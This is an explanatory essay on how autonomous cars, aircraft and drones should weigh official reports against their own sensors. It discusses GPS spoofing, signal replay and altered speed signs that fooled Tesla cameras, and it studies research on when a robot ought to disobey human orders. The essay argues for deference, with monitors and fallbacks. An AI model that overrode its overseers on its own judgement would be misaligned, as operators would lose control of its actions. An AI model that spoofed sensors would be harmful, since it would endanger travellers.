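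This last result looks more reassuring than it is. The study counted a vehicle as detected if its estimated position was within 5 metres of the true one, which is more than the width of a lane. Take a car in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide. A typical sideways error of 2 metres would put it in the wrong lane about 38% of the time, whereas an error of 0.5 metres would do so about once in 2,000 times. (This assumes normally distributed errors and a single report.)

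For vehicles within 50 metres, which a car's own sensors already detected well, the position error grew as more cars sent messages, at every level of error the researchers tried. The position error stayed below 1 metre when the messages were accurate. With poor sensors and poor satellite positions, the median was below 2 metres, but the worst 5% of errors exceeded 4 metres.

The messages also created ghost objects, which are vehicles that the software reported but that did not exist. Some appeared even with the most accurate data, mainly at short range. The software allowed only one report from each sender in a group, so a report placed in the wrong group could displace the sender's correct one, which the software then treated as another vehicle. Larger satellite errors produced more ghosts, and a high share of cars with radios made the problem much worse when the sensors were also poor.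 A ghost can make a car brake or swerve needlessly with traffic close behind.

With accurate data, the researchers found no ghosts beyond the range of the car's own sensors. This suggests using messages mainly for what a car can't see itself, and giving them much less weight nearby. Roadside equipment might also report positions more accurately than another car, since it stays at a known location and doesn't depend on a moving satellite receiver. The simulation can't test that, and none of its senders deliberately sent false data.

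### Interference with satellite navigation

A deliberate falsehood is harder to detect than an accidental error, because whoever falsifies the data can choose values that look normal. A fresh report from beside the runway could give a false visibility of up to about 1.7 times the true value and still pass the consistency test described earlier.

Aircraft face this problem with satellite navigation. The signals are so weak when they reach the earth that a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). A jammed receiver usually reports that it has lost its position, but a spoofed one may continue to give a position that looks precise and is wrong. Much of the interference comes from conflict zones, where armed forces aim it at drones and missiles but it also reaches airliners. IATA found that losses of GPS signal on aircraft rose by 220% between 2021 and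 2024.

An autopilot that follows a false position can take an aircraft off its route. Integrity monitoring offers limited protection because it checks for one satellite signal that is inconsistent with the others, and a spoofer can imitate a whole consistent set. Many aircraft also get the time from satellites. A false date can disrupt data links and make valid security certificates appear expired, so the interference may disable a defence against other false data.

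A wrong position also affects terrain warnings. The system may warn of a mountain that isn't there or give no warning of one that is. Some equipment keeps using a false position after the aircraft has left the affected area, so a false warning can come much later in the flight.

Crews are generally advised to prepare for interference before entering an affected area and to compare the satellite position with ground beacons and inertial instruments, which track the aircraft's own movement. The interference doesn't reach either of these sources. Crews should also report the problem to air traffic control and be ready to navigate without satellites.

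False terrain warnings can also do harm long after the interference ends, because crews may learn to ignore genuine ones. As an invented example, suppose that a fleet receives 20 genuine warnings a year and crews respond properly to 98% of them. On average, crews mishandle one genuine warning every two and a half years. If repeated false alarms reduce the response rate to 80%, they mishandle four a year. Distrust of the navigation system led the Nauru Airlines crew to ignore genuine warnings, and widespread interference gives every crew a reason for such distrust.

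A crew can safely dismiss a terrain warning at 35,000 feet, because that is higher than any mountain on earth and the warning must be false unless the altimeter is badly wrong. In cloud near an airport, the crew may have no such evidence, and climbing is the safer response even if most recent warnings were false. Software won't become complacent the way a person does, but its designers could make it ignore real warnings too if they suppress terrain warnings whenever interference seems likely.

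### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature protects a message by attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The receiver checks the code with a matching public key. If the check succeeds, the message came from the key's holder and nobody altered it on the way. Europe has such a system for messages between vehicles and road equipment.

The signature doesn't show that the message is true. Van de Sluis and colleagues point out that a trusted provider can still send wrong or outdated information. If the Paris controller had sent her wrong pressure setting as a signed message, it would have passed every security check. A signed time stamp can show how old a message is, but the road authority may have sent a fresh message based on an old record.

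The European satellite system Galileo has run an authentication service since 2025 for the orbit and clock data its satellites broadcast. The service adds codes to the data and releases the keys for checking them a little later, when it is too late to use them for a forgery. A receiver can then confirm that the data came from Galileo if its own clock is roughly correct.

But a receiver calculates its position from the signals' travel time as well as their data. If someone records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it with a short delay, the data can still pass the check even though the measured distance is wrong. Authentication therefore makes spoofing harder but does not prove that the position is right, and it protects only receivers designed to use it. European rules require ISA systems with satellite positioning to be compatible with Galileo, but a compatible receiver does not necessarily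 check the codes.

### Deceiving the car's own sensors

Distrusting outside data would not solve the problem, because people can deceive a car's own sensors too. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee slightly altered a 35 mph sign. The cameras in two Teslas built in 2016 read it as 85 mph, and the cars began to accelerate under cruise control. A person would probably have noticed that the sign looked odd, or at least that 85 mph made no sense on that road.

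McAfee found that a newer version of the camera did not make this mistake, although it tested that version only briefly. Cars also now have better maps to compare with the signs. But ISA has put sign recognition into every new car in the European Union, and its approval tests use undamaged signs. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) still lists altered traffic signs among the ways to mislead a car's perception.

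They also explain why the usual defences are incomplete. Extra sensors of the same type help against random faults, but an attack on that type can affect them all. Comparing readings with other vehicles works only when some are within radio range. Combining a camera with a laser scanner is better, but can fail against a coordinated attack on both. Their own design detects unusual behaviour and switches to a separate, verified backup. It detected a blinded depth camera and tampered software on a small research vehicle. However, it needs an accurate model of normal behaviour, because a poor one would cause false alarms or miss real attacks.

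A car could treat increases and reductions in the speed limit differently. It could slow down on the basis of a sign alone, but speed up only if the higher limit was also on the map or confirmed by the road operator. The altered sign in the McAfee test would then have had no effect, and the car would still obey a temporary limit at roadworks. However, a car with an old map would sometimes drive too slowly after a limit had been raised, and a false low limit could still make it slow down in fast traffic.

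## When may a system's own observations change the official record?

When American airports rate slippery runways, one pilot's report of poor braking can lower a runway's official rating, but a report of good braking can't raise it without other evidence. Pilots have a harder time changing a weather report in either direction. In May 2026, the FAA proposed a rule that would let it approve more sources of official weather information, which could eventually include cameras and drones.

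### How a runway gets its code

The current rating system grew out of an accident at Chicago's Midway Airport on 8 December 2005. A Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 landed in snow, slid off the end of the runway and hit a car on the road outside, killing a six-year-old boy. Pilots who landed earlier had given mixed reports of the braking.

The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew's late use of reverse thrust. The FAA also found that the industry lacked adequate guidance for runways covered with snow, slush or ice (*Airport Field Condition Assessments and Winter Operations Safety*, 2016). A rulemaking committee concluded that pilots needed current reports in terms that relate directly to how well their aircraft will stop.

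Airports have used the resulting codes since October 2016. Each code covers types and depths of contaminant that affect braking to a similar degree, according to aircraft manufacturers' data.

| Code | Surface | Braking, in pilots' terms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Dry | No term |
| 5 | Frost, or up to 1/8 inch of water, slush or snow | Good |
| 4 | Compacted snow at −15 °C or colder | Good to medium |
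| 3 | Compacted snow above −15 °C, more than 1/8 inch of snow, snow over compacted snow, or a runway known to be slippery when wet | Medium |
| 2 | More than 1/8 inch of water or slush | Medium to poor |
| 1 | Ice | Poor |
| 0 | Wet ice, slush or snow over ice, or water over compacted snow | Nil |

Airport staff inspect each third of the runway and record the type, depth and extent of any contaminants. They enter these details in the NOTAM system, which publishes notices to pilots. If contaminants cover more than 25% of the runway, or of the width that ploughs have cleared, the system calculates a code for each third. A report of 5/5/2 could mean that deep slush lies on the last third. Aircraft operators must then work out whether they have enough runway. At 25% or less, the airport reports the contaminants without a code.

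The system does not accept a code of 0. It prompts the airport to close the runway until the surface is safe.

### Lowering a code and raising it

The airport can lower a code after the system has calculated it. Readings from a friction-measuring device, the way an airport vehicle brakes or steers, and pilots' reports can all justify a reduction. The airport uses its judgement, and the FAA's *Airport Operators FAQS* allows a reduction at any time.

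The airport may raise a code only if it meets all these conditions:

- The code is 0 or 1.
- A properly calibrated and operated friction device gives a reading of at least 40 for that third of the runway.
- All other observations, including vehicle braking, support the higher code.
- The new code is no higher than 3.
- The airport keeps monitoring the surface while the higher code applies, and confirms that any sand or other treatment is still working.

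Suppose a quarter of an inch of slush covers one third of a runway, which gives that third a code of 2. If a pilot reports "poor" braking, the airport can lower the code to 1. If the pilot reports "good" braking, the code stays at 2, because observations can't raise a 2. To raise the code, the airport has to remove slush until no more than an eighth of an inch remains, at which point the surface qualifies for a 5.

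Reports of bad braking can also trigger a new inspection. According to Technique Brief's *Runway Condition Assessments*, an unofficial guide for pilots, the airport should assess the runway after two consecutive reports of "poor" braking that follow better ones. After one report of "nil" braking, it closes the runway until it can check the surface. The National Academies' *Runway Surface Assessment and Reporting Best Practices*, written under an earlier version of the FAA's guidance, describes some airports that monitor the runway continuously instead of waiting for two reports of poor braking.

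This caution is reasonable because pilots' reports vary widely, even for the same surface. A pilot's impression depends on the aircraft's type and weight, and it covers only the part of the runway where the pilot used the brakes. An optimistic report is also more dangerous than a pessimistic one. An aircraft slowing steadily from 120 knots stops in about 950 metres at 2 metres per second squared, but needs about 1,270 metres at 1.5. A crew that expects the shorter distance but needs the longer one may not have the extra 320 metres of runway.

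Friction devices are not reliable enough to justify raising a code on their own. The FAA has found no consistent relationship between their readings and aircraft braking, and it no longer lets airports publish the readings. It also considers current devices unreliable above 40 on a contaminated runway. Because the threshold for raising a code is also 40, it sits at the edge of the devices' useful range, which is a good reason to require every other observation to support the change.

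### Braking measured by the aircraft

An aircraft can calculate the friction between its tyres and the runway from its own deceleration. Ignoring smaller forces such as the drag of slush on the wheels, the braking coefficient is

μ = (ma − D − R) / (mg − L)

where m is the aircraft's mass, a its deceleration, D the air resistance, R the reverse thrust, g the acceleration of gravity and L the lift that the wings still produce. Suppose a 60-tonne aircraft slows at 2 metres per second squared, which takes a force of 120 kilonewtons (kN). If air resistance supplies 25 kN and reverse thrust 35, the brakes supply the other 60. With 500 kN of weight on the wheels, μ is 0.12.

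This result shows how slippery the runway is only if braking reached the limit of the available grip. An anti-skid system releases the brakes when the wheels start to slip, so its activity shows that the aircraft had reached that limit. If the pilot braked gently, the runway may offer far more grip than 0.12. Gentle braking can therefore prove that a runway is at least fairly good, but not that it is slippery. Official codes make little use of this evidence because favorable observations rarely raise them.

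After the Midway accident, the NTSB asked the FAA to study whether airliners could routinely calculate and transmit their braking ability. Airbus has since developed software to calculate this. The FAA's 2016 matrix has columns for friction devices, airport vehicles and pilots' reports, but none for a figure the aircraft computes. ICAO's international version includes observations of an aeroplane's deceleration, which may make it easier to include such a figure.

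In the United States, a pilot can use the computed figure when making a report, and an airport can consider it when deciding whether to lower a code. An aircraft without a pilot would need another way to report braking conditions, since the FAA defines a braking report as one made by a pilot. An automatic report could be more consistent than a human one if it also included whether the brakes had reached the limit of grip and on which part of the runway.

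### Who may issue official weather

A runway inspection at least considers what pilots report, but the rules for weather depend more strictly on who issues the report. The FAA's *Flexibility Enhancements of Weather Reporting Systems* (2026) explains that several of these rules still require reports from the National Weather Service, which no longer issues them. On 22 May 2026, the FAA published a proposal to correct the outdated wording under docket FAA-2026-5479.

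The FAA and the weather service agreed in 2013 to move the certification, training and inspection of weather observers to the FAA. Most observer programmes moved that March, and the last, which covered places the others didn't, followed in October 2015. The proposal would not change the weather service's role in producing aviation forecasts. It would redefine ground visibility as the prevailing visibility that the FAA or an accredited observer reports.

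The proposal would also change who can approve other sources. At present, an airline in the 48 contiguous states may use an alternative weather report only if the National Weather Service has approved its source. The weather service has no formal process for approving sources, so airlines usually ask the FAA for an exemption. For charter and commuter flights, the FAA writes to the weather service, which investigates the source with an FAA office. The FAA calls this process cumbersome and says operators seldom use it.

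Under the proposal, the FAA could approve a source directly, as it already can for airline flights outside the 48 contiguous states. A report from that source would have the same legal force as an FAA report, so it could bar an airline flight from continuing past the final approach fix. The FAA wants new sources to be reliable and to add to safety, but the proposed airline rules set no minimum accuracy, so much would depend on the conditions of each approval.

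The proposal draws on a safety panel that met in February 2024 to consider "analysed weather", meaning weather information from sources other than the approved ground stations. The term covers computer estimates of current conditions, observations from drones or weather cameras, and surface sensors that the FAA has not approved for METARs. The panel considered using this information where an airport has no approved sensor or part of its report is missing. It looked at every element of a METAR, including visibility, wind and pressure.

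The panel found hazards but concluded that they would be low, and no greater than in today's system, if operators allowed for the data's age and errors, including differences between places. It also decided that the FAA didn't need a plan to monitor the results. That conclusion seems too confident for such a broad group of sources, since a drone's camera and a computer estimate can fail in very different ways.

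The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), updated on 15 September, still listed the rule as a proposal, although the comment period had ended on 22 June.

The proposal still allows the pilot of a charter or commuter flight under visual rules to rely on their own observations, or those of another competent person, if no official report is available. The pilot can use these observations to fill a gap in the record, but not to replace an existing report.

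### Filling in for a failed sensor

When an airport's sensor fails, the missing reading can ground aircraft even in good weather. *A Quality Assessment of the Real-Time Mesoscale Analysis (RTMA) for Aviation* (Morris, 2020) describes a flight from Columbus, Georgia, to Atlanta that waited 401 minutes in March 2018 because a METAR was missing. By the time technicians repaired the station, the crew had reached the end of their permitted working hours.

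The National Weather Service's Real-Time Mesoscale Analysis (RTMA) is a computer estimate of current weather on a grid, based partly on observations from surrounding stations. It supplies hourly values for about 540 American airports. Operators with FAA approval can use its temperature or altimeter setting when the airport's own sensor fails to report one. NBAA (2015), a business aviation association, explained that RTMA temperatures counted as official reports because the weather service provided them.

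The estimate is less certain than a working sensor's reading, so operators have to add a safety margin. The FAA's *National Weather Service (NWS) Real-Time Mesoscale Analysis (RTMA)*, issued in January 2024, required them to add 4 °C to the temperature. If the altimeter setting was missing, they had to raise the decision height by 100 feet and the required visibility by half a mile. The FAA described the values as 95% accurate with these adjustments.

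The 100-foot margin would cover an altimeter setting about 3.5 hPa too high, but it would not have covered the 10 hPa error at Paris. If "95% accurate" means the margin is large enough 95% of the time, it would be too small about once in 20 uses.

Adding 4 °C is cautious for take-off, because aircraft need more runway in warm air. The same adjustment can be unsafe in very cold air. A pressure altimeter reads too high when the air is colder than standard, so crews at some airports have to correct for the cold. If they use a temperature that is 4 °C too warm, the correction is too small by about 16 feet for every 1,000 feet above the airport.

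The FAA revised the guidance in May 2026. *FAA Revises Real-time Weather Analysis Guidance Following Operator Feedback* (Wilder, 2026) reports that operators had raised concerns about the temperature adjustment, including its effect on winter operations and on approaches at cold airports. The revision still requires operators to use an adjusted temperature for take-off and landing calculations and, if the altimeter setting is missing, to add the same 100 feet and half a mile to their minimums.

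RTMA also shows how a substitute can introduce a new common cause of error. In February 2024, less than two months after the FAA issued its guidance, the National Weather Service announced that it would withdraw the altimeter settings for every station. Its *Minor RTMA Upgrade to Version 2.10.6* (2024) explains that the calculation needed correcting. An error in shared software can affect hundreds of airports at once, while a failed pressure sensor affects only one. This is a strong reason to monitor new sources after approval, although the 2024 panel considered such monitoring unnecessary. The weather service has presumably fixed the problem, since the 2026 guidance still covers altimeter settings.

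Under the guidance, an airport whose visibility sensor has failed can't use RTMA to replace the reading, although the proposed rule could allow the FAA to approve some other estimate later.

### Reporting a faulty station

A wrong sensor reading is harder to deal with than a missing one, because the false value stays in the official report until someone notices. The FAA plans a public web page, the Surface Weather Status Dashboard, where people can report such faults. The FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published on 11 May, explains that anyone, including pilots, may fill in a short form.

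The FAA would verify each report before opening a repair request for the technicians responsible. The station's status would appear on the agency's weather camera website within 30 minutes after the FAA logs the request, so the total delay would also include the time needed for verification. A report from an aircraft already on approach would not help that aircraft, but it might help later flights.

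An autonomous aircraft could detect many of these faults with the consistency test, but it could also send too many false alarms. The FAA expects about 1,825 reports a year, or five a day. Suppose a fleet makes 200 landings a day and compares its visibility estimate with the airport's each time. At the 3.84 threshold, chance alone would produce about ten reports a day, twice the total the FAA expects. Raising the threshold to 10.83 would cut this to about one every five days. The fleet could also wait to report an error until several aircraft had found it at the same station, though this wouldn't help if the aircraft all shared a fault.

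### Weather rules for drones

For small drones, the operator's own observation already decides whether visibility is sufficient. Part 107, the federal regulation that covers most commercial drones under 55 pounds, generally requires visibility of at least 3 miles from the control station. The remote pilot judges this by how far away they can see and identify prominent objects. The rule doesn't refer to METARs, so a METAR showing 2 miles of visibility at a nearby airport doesn't automatically prevent a flight.

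This works because Part 107 normally requires someone to keep the drone in sight, so the person who judges the visibility is close to the air the drone will fly through. If a drone delivers packages 20 miles from its control room, clear air outside the control room is weak evidence of good visibility along the route.

The FAA has proposed separate rules, Part 108, for drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025), a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens, lists an approved area of operation, checks before each flight and a usual ceiling of 400 feet. Operators would also have to follow the manufacturer's instructions. If those include a maximum wind speed, the operator would need a wind reading for the route, and the wind at an airport may differ greatly from the wind between buildings.

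The weather sources that the final rule will require or accept are still unknown. The FAA sent the rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, and Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the rule's content was not public. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline for issuing it.

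Private companies could supply some of the missing weather data. *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (AIN, 2026) describes a companion proposal, Part 146, for third-party services that support drone flights. In 2023, the standards organization ASTM International published a specification for weather information providers. The specification gives companies and regulators a common basis for judging weather data, but meeting it doesn't by itself make a report official.

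### When the operator supplies the evidence

Drone operators have a good case for using their own sensors. Airport stations are often miles from a delivery route, and Waymo found the same problem when it tried to map San Francisco's fog from official stations. A sensor at the landing site would greatly reduce the error that comes from relying on distant or old readings. If operators shared their readings, other aircraft would benefit too.

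The operator earns money when the reading permits a flight, so it can benefit from choosing among sensors without falsifying any reading. Suppose the true visibility is 2.7 miles, the minimum is 3, and each sensor has a typical error of 20%. One sensor chosen in advance will wrongly show at least 3 miles about 30% of the time. If the operator has three sensors with independent errors and may use the highest reading, the chance of wrongly permitting the flight rises to about 66%.

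The federal rule that a location can have only one official observation at a time keeps an operator from choosing among conflicting readings. An approval for a private source could do the same by specifying which sensor counts before the operator sees any readings. The operator could still cancel a flight based on its other sensors, since it gains nothing from making conditions look worse than they are.

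Aviation already accepts some such conflicts of interest. Airports assess their own runways, although they lose business when they close one. The code system limits their discretion by calculating each runway's code from a physical description and making the code hard to raise. Airline employees have made official weather observations at some small airports, under the same certification and inspection as other observers. The proposed wording, "a source approved by the Administrator", doesn't prevent the FAA from approving a source that the operator owns.

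A separate weather company would have less stake in any particular flight than the drone operator. But if the operator pays the company and can easily replace it, the company has a reason to avoid readings that keep drones on the ground. The FAA could check for bias by comparing a private sensor with an approved station nearby. This is hardest in the places that most need a new source, because they have the least official coverage.

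## How should the rule for an autonomous system be written?

A drone operator that wants to rely on its own sensors has to decide beforehand how much authority to give them. The best of the simple policies compared at the start depends on how often each source is wrong, how serious each kind of error is, and whether the system can stop safely.

### Comparing the policies

Suppose the official source wrongly favours going in 2% of cases where conditions are unacceptable, and wrongly favours stopping in 3% of cases where they are acceptable. The system's own sensors make these errors at rates of 5% and 4%. All four rates are assumptions, and an operator may struggle to find real figures. ASSURE's *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), an FAA-sponsored drone study, describes data on drone hazards and accidents as scarce.

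| Policy | False go | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| The official figure decides | 2% | 3% |
| Own sensors decide | 5% | 4% |
| Either source can veto | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| Either source can permit | 6.9% | 0.12% |

The last two rows assume that the two sources' errors are independent, so the veto policy's rates are 0.02 × 0.05 for a false go and 1 − 0.97 × 0.96 for a false stop. Letting either source permit the action makes false stops rarer and false goes more common than under the veto policy. The table omits weighted averages because their errors depend on the size of each reading, not only on whether it is above or below the minimum.

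Now suppose that half of the official false goes have a cause that also produces false goes from the sensors, such as a fog bank that neither the station nor the camera can detect. Both sources then fail together from this cause in 1% of unacceptable conditions, and the veto policy's false-go rate rises from 0.1% to 1.04%. Cameras with a false-go rate of 2.5% instead of 5% would lower the policy's rate only to 1.02% if the shared failures remained.

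### What an error costs

Let p be the probability that conditions are unacceptable, given all the evidence, and let C be the cost of a false go divided by the cost of a false stop. The expected cost of going is then pC and that of stopping is 1 − p, so the system should proceed only if

p < 1 / (C + 1)

If a false go is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop (C = 1,000), p must be below about 0.1%. If it is 100 times as bad, the limit is about 1%. Choosing C means weighing lives against delays, so a regulator is a better candidate to choose it than the company that pays for the delays.

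Suppose conditions are unacceptable on 10% of approaches. With the error rates above, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities.

| Readings | Chance that conditions are unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Both favour going | 0.012% |
| Only the official figure favours going | 5.2% |
| Only the sensors favour going | 15.9% |
| Both favour stopping | 98.9% |

Only the first row is below the 0.1% limit, so the system should stop whenever the sources conflict. Most of these stops will be unnecessary, because conditions are acceptable in about 95% of the conflicts in the second row and 84% of those in the third. An operator that judged the rule by its share of unnecessary stops would abandon it too soon. With the common cause, the figure in the first row rises to about 0.12%, slightly above the limit. Even when the two sources agreed, the system would then need a third source that the common cause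 doesn't affect.

At the same error rates, and with independent errors, the veto policy has the lowest expected loss only if a false go is more than about 18 times as bad as a false stop. Between about 5 and 18 times, letting the official figure decide is best, and below 5, letting either source permit the action is best. Relying on the sensors alone is never best here, because they err more often in both directions. Close to the runway, the sensors' error rates may be lower than the report's, which would change the ranking.

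### Why obey a doubtful figure?

In the third row, the official figure rules out a landing that would be safe 84% of the time. The harm a crash would do is reason enough to follow the figure. But if an aircraft with much better sensors calculated a risk below 0.1%, the remaining arguments for following the report would be about how other people can check the decision and rely on it.

An investigator can look up a published figure years later, whereas a camera's estimate depends on the software version and settings at the time. With a published figure, aircraft from different manufacturers also all use the same value. Responsibility is clearer too, because a named body is accountable for the measurement and the operator is accountable for following it.

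Relying on the official weather report also protects against selecting favourable readings, because rereading the same report gives the same answer. A system that keeps checking its cameras and acts on the first favourable result has the same problem as an operator that picks the most favourable of several sensors.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally justified if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by following their own judgement. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, identifies two further conditions in Raz's account. The directives should be based on those reasons, and the matter should not be one that people ought to decide for themselves. A landing minimum fits this account fairly well, since its purpose is a safe landing, which the operator already wants.

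Raz also holds that a directive should replace a person's own assessment of the reasons, not just add to it. For example, a system that follows the report except when its sensors disagree always does what its sensors indicate, so it has their assumed error rates of 5% and 4% instead of the report's 2% and 3%. To get the report's lower rates, it has to follow the report even when its sensors disagree.

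This argument supports obeying an official report when landing is prohibited. It doesn't count against letting the system refuse to land because of its own sensor readings, since a favourable report only permits a landing and never requires one.

### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Raz uses a long sum to distinguish clear mistakes from great ones. If exactly one of thirty numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by very little. Another total might be wrong by thousands, but nobody could tell without redoing the sum. If every great mistake cancelled an authority's directive, people would have to repeat the authority's reasoning each time, and the authority would be of no use to them. Raz leaves open whether clear mistakes cancel a directive.

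A designer could use this distinction to limit when software may reject an official figure. A 100 mph speed limit on a British road and a weather report with yesterday's date are clear mistakes. A visibility report of twice the true value is a large error, but the consistency test may not distinguish it from the normal error of an older report. The rule could list the clear mistakes and require the system to treat those figures as missing. It should not let the system substitute its own estimate, because the system could then gain permission through a faulty report.

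Raz's account has met several objections. Placani (2021) stresses that an authority must be knowable, meaning that people can recognise it as legitimate, and Kirby asks whether they must also reliably believe that it meets Raz's conditions. A METAR doesn't show whether the station is more accurate than a particular aircraft's cameras in today's fog. The operator has to establish that by comparing past readings from both, for each kind of weather and stage of flight. Without those comparisons, the law may still require obedience, but the claim that obedience gives better results has no support.

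*Second-Order Reasons* (1989) argues, against Raz, that institutions often rely on reasons about how to decide that don't exclude the underlying considerations. For example, an aircraft could give the report extra weight by landing despite it only if the calculated risk were below 0.01% instead of 0.1%. This would avoid some false stops, but an investigator would have to reconstruct the calculation to check the decision.

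*Raz on Authority and Democracy* argues that the legitimacy of democratic decisions depends partly on fair procedure, which an account based on results leaves out. Procedure may also matter for weather reports. Certified observers follow published standards, so an operator's private sensor could be more accurate and still have a weaker claim to bind everyone else. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz acknowledges that many people found his account too thin, and he modifies parts of it while defending the rest.

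The most practical objection to uniform treatment is that if every aircraft defers to the same wrong figure, they all make the same mistake. This is another reason to keep the sensors' veto.

A system could instead learn how far to trust a source. *The Constitutional Filter* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2024) does this for a program that predicts ships' movements by assuming they obey certain rules. When a ship's behaviour clashes with those rules, the program relies less on the rules and returns to ordinary tracking. The same idea could help an aircraft estimate visibility. It would be less suitable for deciding whether a landing is permitted, because the effective rule would change with the aircraft's recent experience.

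### Orders and measurements

Researchers have studied a similar question about robots that receive orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, model a person who knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order. The person gives order a in situation s with probability proportional to

exp(Q(s, a) / β)

where Q is the action's value to the person and β measures how erratic the orders are. When β is close to 0, the person almost always gives the best order. When β is very large, the orders are nearly random.

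Milli and colleagues study a robot that uses past orders to estimate what the person wants, then either obeys or chooses another action. A robot that always obeys does exactly as well as the orders it receives. They prove that the best possible robot never does worse than the obedient one on average, and does better if the person makes mistakes, but only by sometimes disobeying.

The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to the person, robots whose models lacked some of the features disobeyed too often. Some would have done better by always obeying. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still did better than they would have by always obeying.

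Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked whether its model could explain each one. If too many were unexplained, the robot inferred that its model was missing something and kept obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should "err on the side of obedience" until their models are reliable.

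The proof is about obeying orders, which are evidence of what a person wants. A visibility report is evidence about the air, so the proof doesn't show that aircraft should defer to weather reports. The problem of an incomplete model still applies, though. Software that makes no allowance for shallow fog may assign a very high probability to a report being wrong when it is right. An operator could adapt the safeguard by having the system follow the official figure during a trial period and recording what it would have done using its sensors. If the sensors often disagreed with a reliable station for no known reason, the operator should keep deferring to the station.

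### When stopping is dangerous

The main weakness of the veto policy is that stopping is not always safe. An aircraft low on fuel may not be able to reach another airport, and a car that stops in a junction may be hit from the side. A false stop then does much more harm, so C falls and the veto policy may no longer be the best choice. A rule therefore has to define the safe action for each phase, and when that action is no longer available.

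| Phase | Safe action | Available until |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft before take-off | Stay on the ground | It is too fast to stop on the runway |
| Aircraft waiting to begin final approach | Hold or divert | It has only enough fuel to divert |
| Aircraft below decision height | Climb away | It lacks the fuel or power for another attempt |
| Car approaching a junction | Stop before it | It is closer than its stopping distance |
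| Car in a junction | Clear the junction, then stop | Traffic blocks the exit |

The limits can be close. Suppose an aircraft has fuel for 50 minutes, needs 25 to reach its alternate airport and must keep 20 in reserve. It can wait 5 minutes for a better weather report before it has to leave. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop. If its sensors and a roadside warning disagree when it is 20 metres from the junction, stopping short is no longer an option at that rate of braking. (A collision alert has no safe action of this kind, so the rule has to specify which command to follow.)

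### A monitor with a fallback

Run-time assurance is a way to enforce such limits while a system operates. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its use on an F-16 fighter in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

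The design separates the main controller, which may be a person or complex software, from a simpler safety mechanism. A monitor checks the system's condition and the main controller's proposed command. The monitor lets safe commands through, and a backup controller changes unsafe ones or takes over.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 mph, two feet from a wall. The car still meets the requirement not to crash, but braking can't stop it in time. They therefore count a condition as safe only if the system can keep meeting its requirements from then on. For the aircraft waiting for a weather report, the monitor would have to trigger the diversion while 45 minutes of fuel remained, even if the planning software still predicted that the fog would clear.

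A small monitor and a simple fallback make complex software easier to approve, because engineers can verify them more thoroughly than a neural network and don't have to repeat that work whenever they update the main controller. A monitor could also have helped in San Antonio, where a Waymo detected floodwater and drove on, if the monitor had been able to stop the car in response.

Hobbs and colleagues caution that the guarantee fails if the real system differs significantly from the model that engineers used to prove it safe. It can also fail if the monitor receives bad data. At Paris, a monitor that took its height from the wrongly set altimeters would have shown the aircraft on the correct path. The monitor therefore needs at least one data source that doesn't share the main controller's likely errors.

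### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for light aircraft and small jets, uses different sources at different stages of a flight. It selects an airport, flies there, lands and stops without a pilot. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* dates its first certification to May 2020 and reports that more than 15 aircraft models now offer it.

A passenger can start Autoland with a button. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it can also start by itself after erratic flying or an automatic emergency descent, if the pilot doesn't respond to its prompts.

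Garmin Autoland selects a destination largely from data sent to the aircraft. Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland*, written before the system was certified, explains that it uses weather from satellite and ground datalinks but not from the aircraft's own radar. A radar beam must be adjusted for the aircraft's height and attitude to give a good picture of the rain ahead. The software also takes account of fuel, terrain and runway length. Garmin requires the runway to have a GPS approach with both horizontal and vertical guidance.

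If the aircraft is more than 20 minutes from landing, the system forecasts how the weather will move. It can then hold until a storm passes or choose another airport. *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021) adds that the system selects a new destination if precipitation at the first one exceeds its limit. According to Twin & Turbine, an aircraft already in rain heavier than its normal limit will continue through it, while still avoiding heavy rain ahead.

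At the final approach fix, the choice of airport becomes final and on-board equipment guides the landing. GPS keeps the aircraft on the descent path. Just before touchdown, a radar altimeter (also called a radio altimeter) helps determine when to raise the nose. Garmin first tried to land using GPS alone, with mixed results. In Avionics News (2021), a speaker explains that GPS altitude isn't accurate enough for this and that some runways slope.

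Autoland also starts with a pressure setting estimated from GPS, so a controller's misstatement, like the one at Paris, would not affect it. But this makes it more dependent on GPS, which also supplies its position and descent path. If the signal disappears, the aircraft flies straight on and does not try to land until GPS returns. This fallback may not protect against a false signal.

Autoland operates without much of the official information available. According to the FAA notice, which mentions only the first three certified models, it doesn't check notices about closed runways, receive braking reports or change its route when controllers ask. It also has no link to the collision-avoidance system. To compensate, it broadcasts its intentions and waits 25 seconds before manoeuvring towards the airport, so that controllers can move other traffic.

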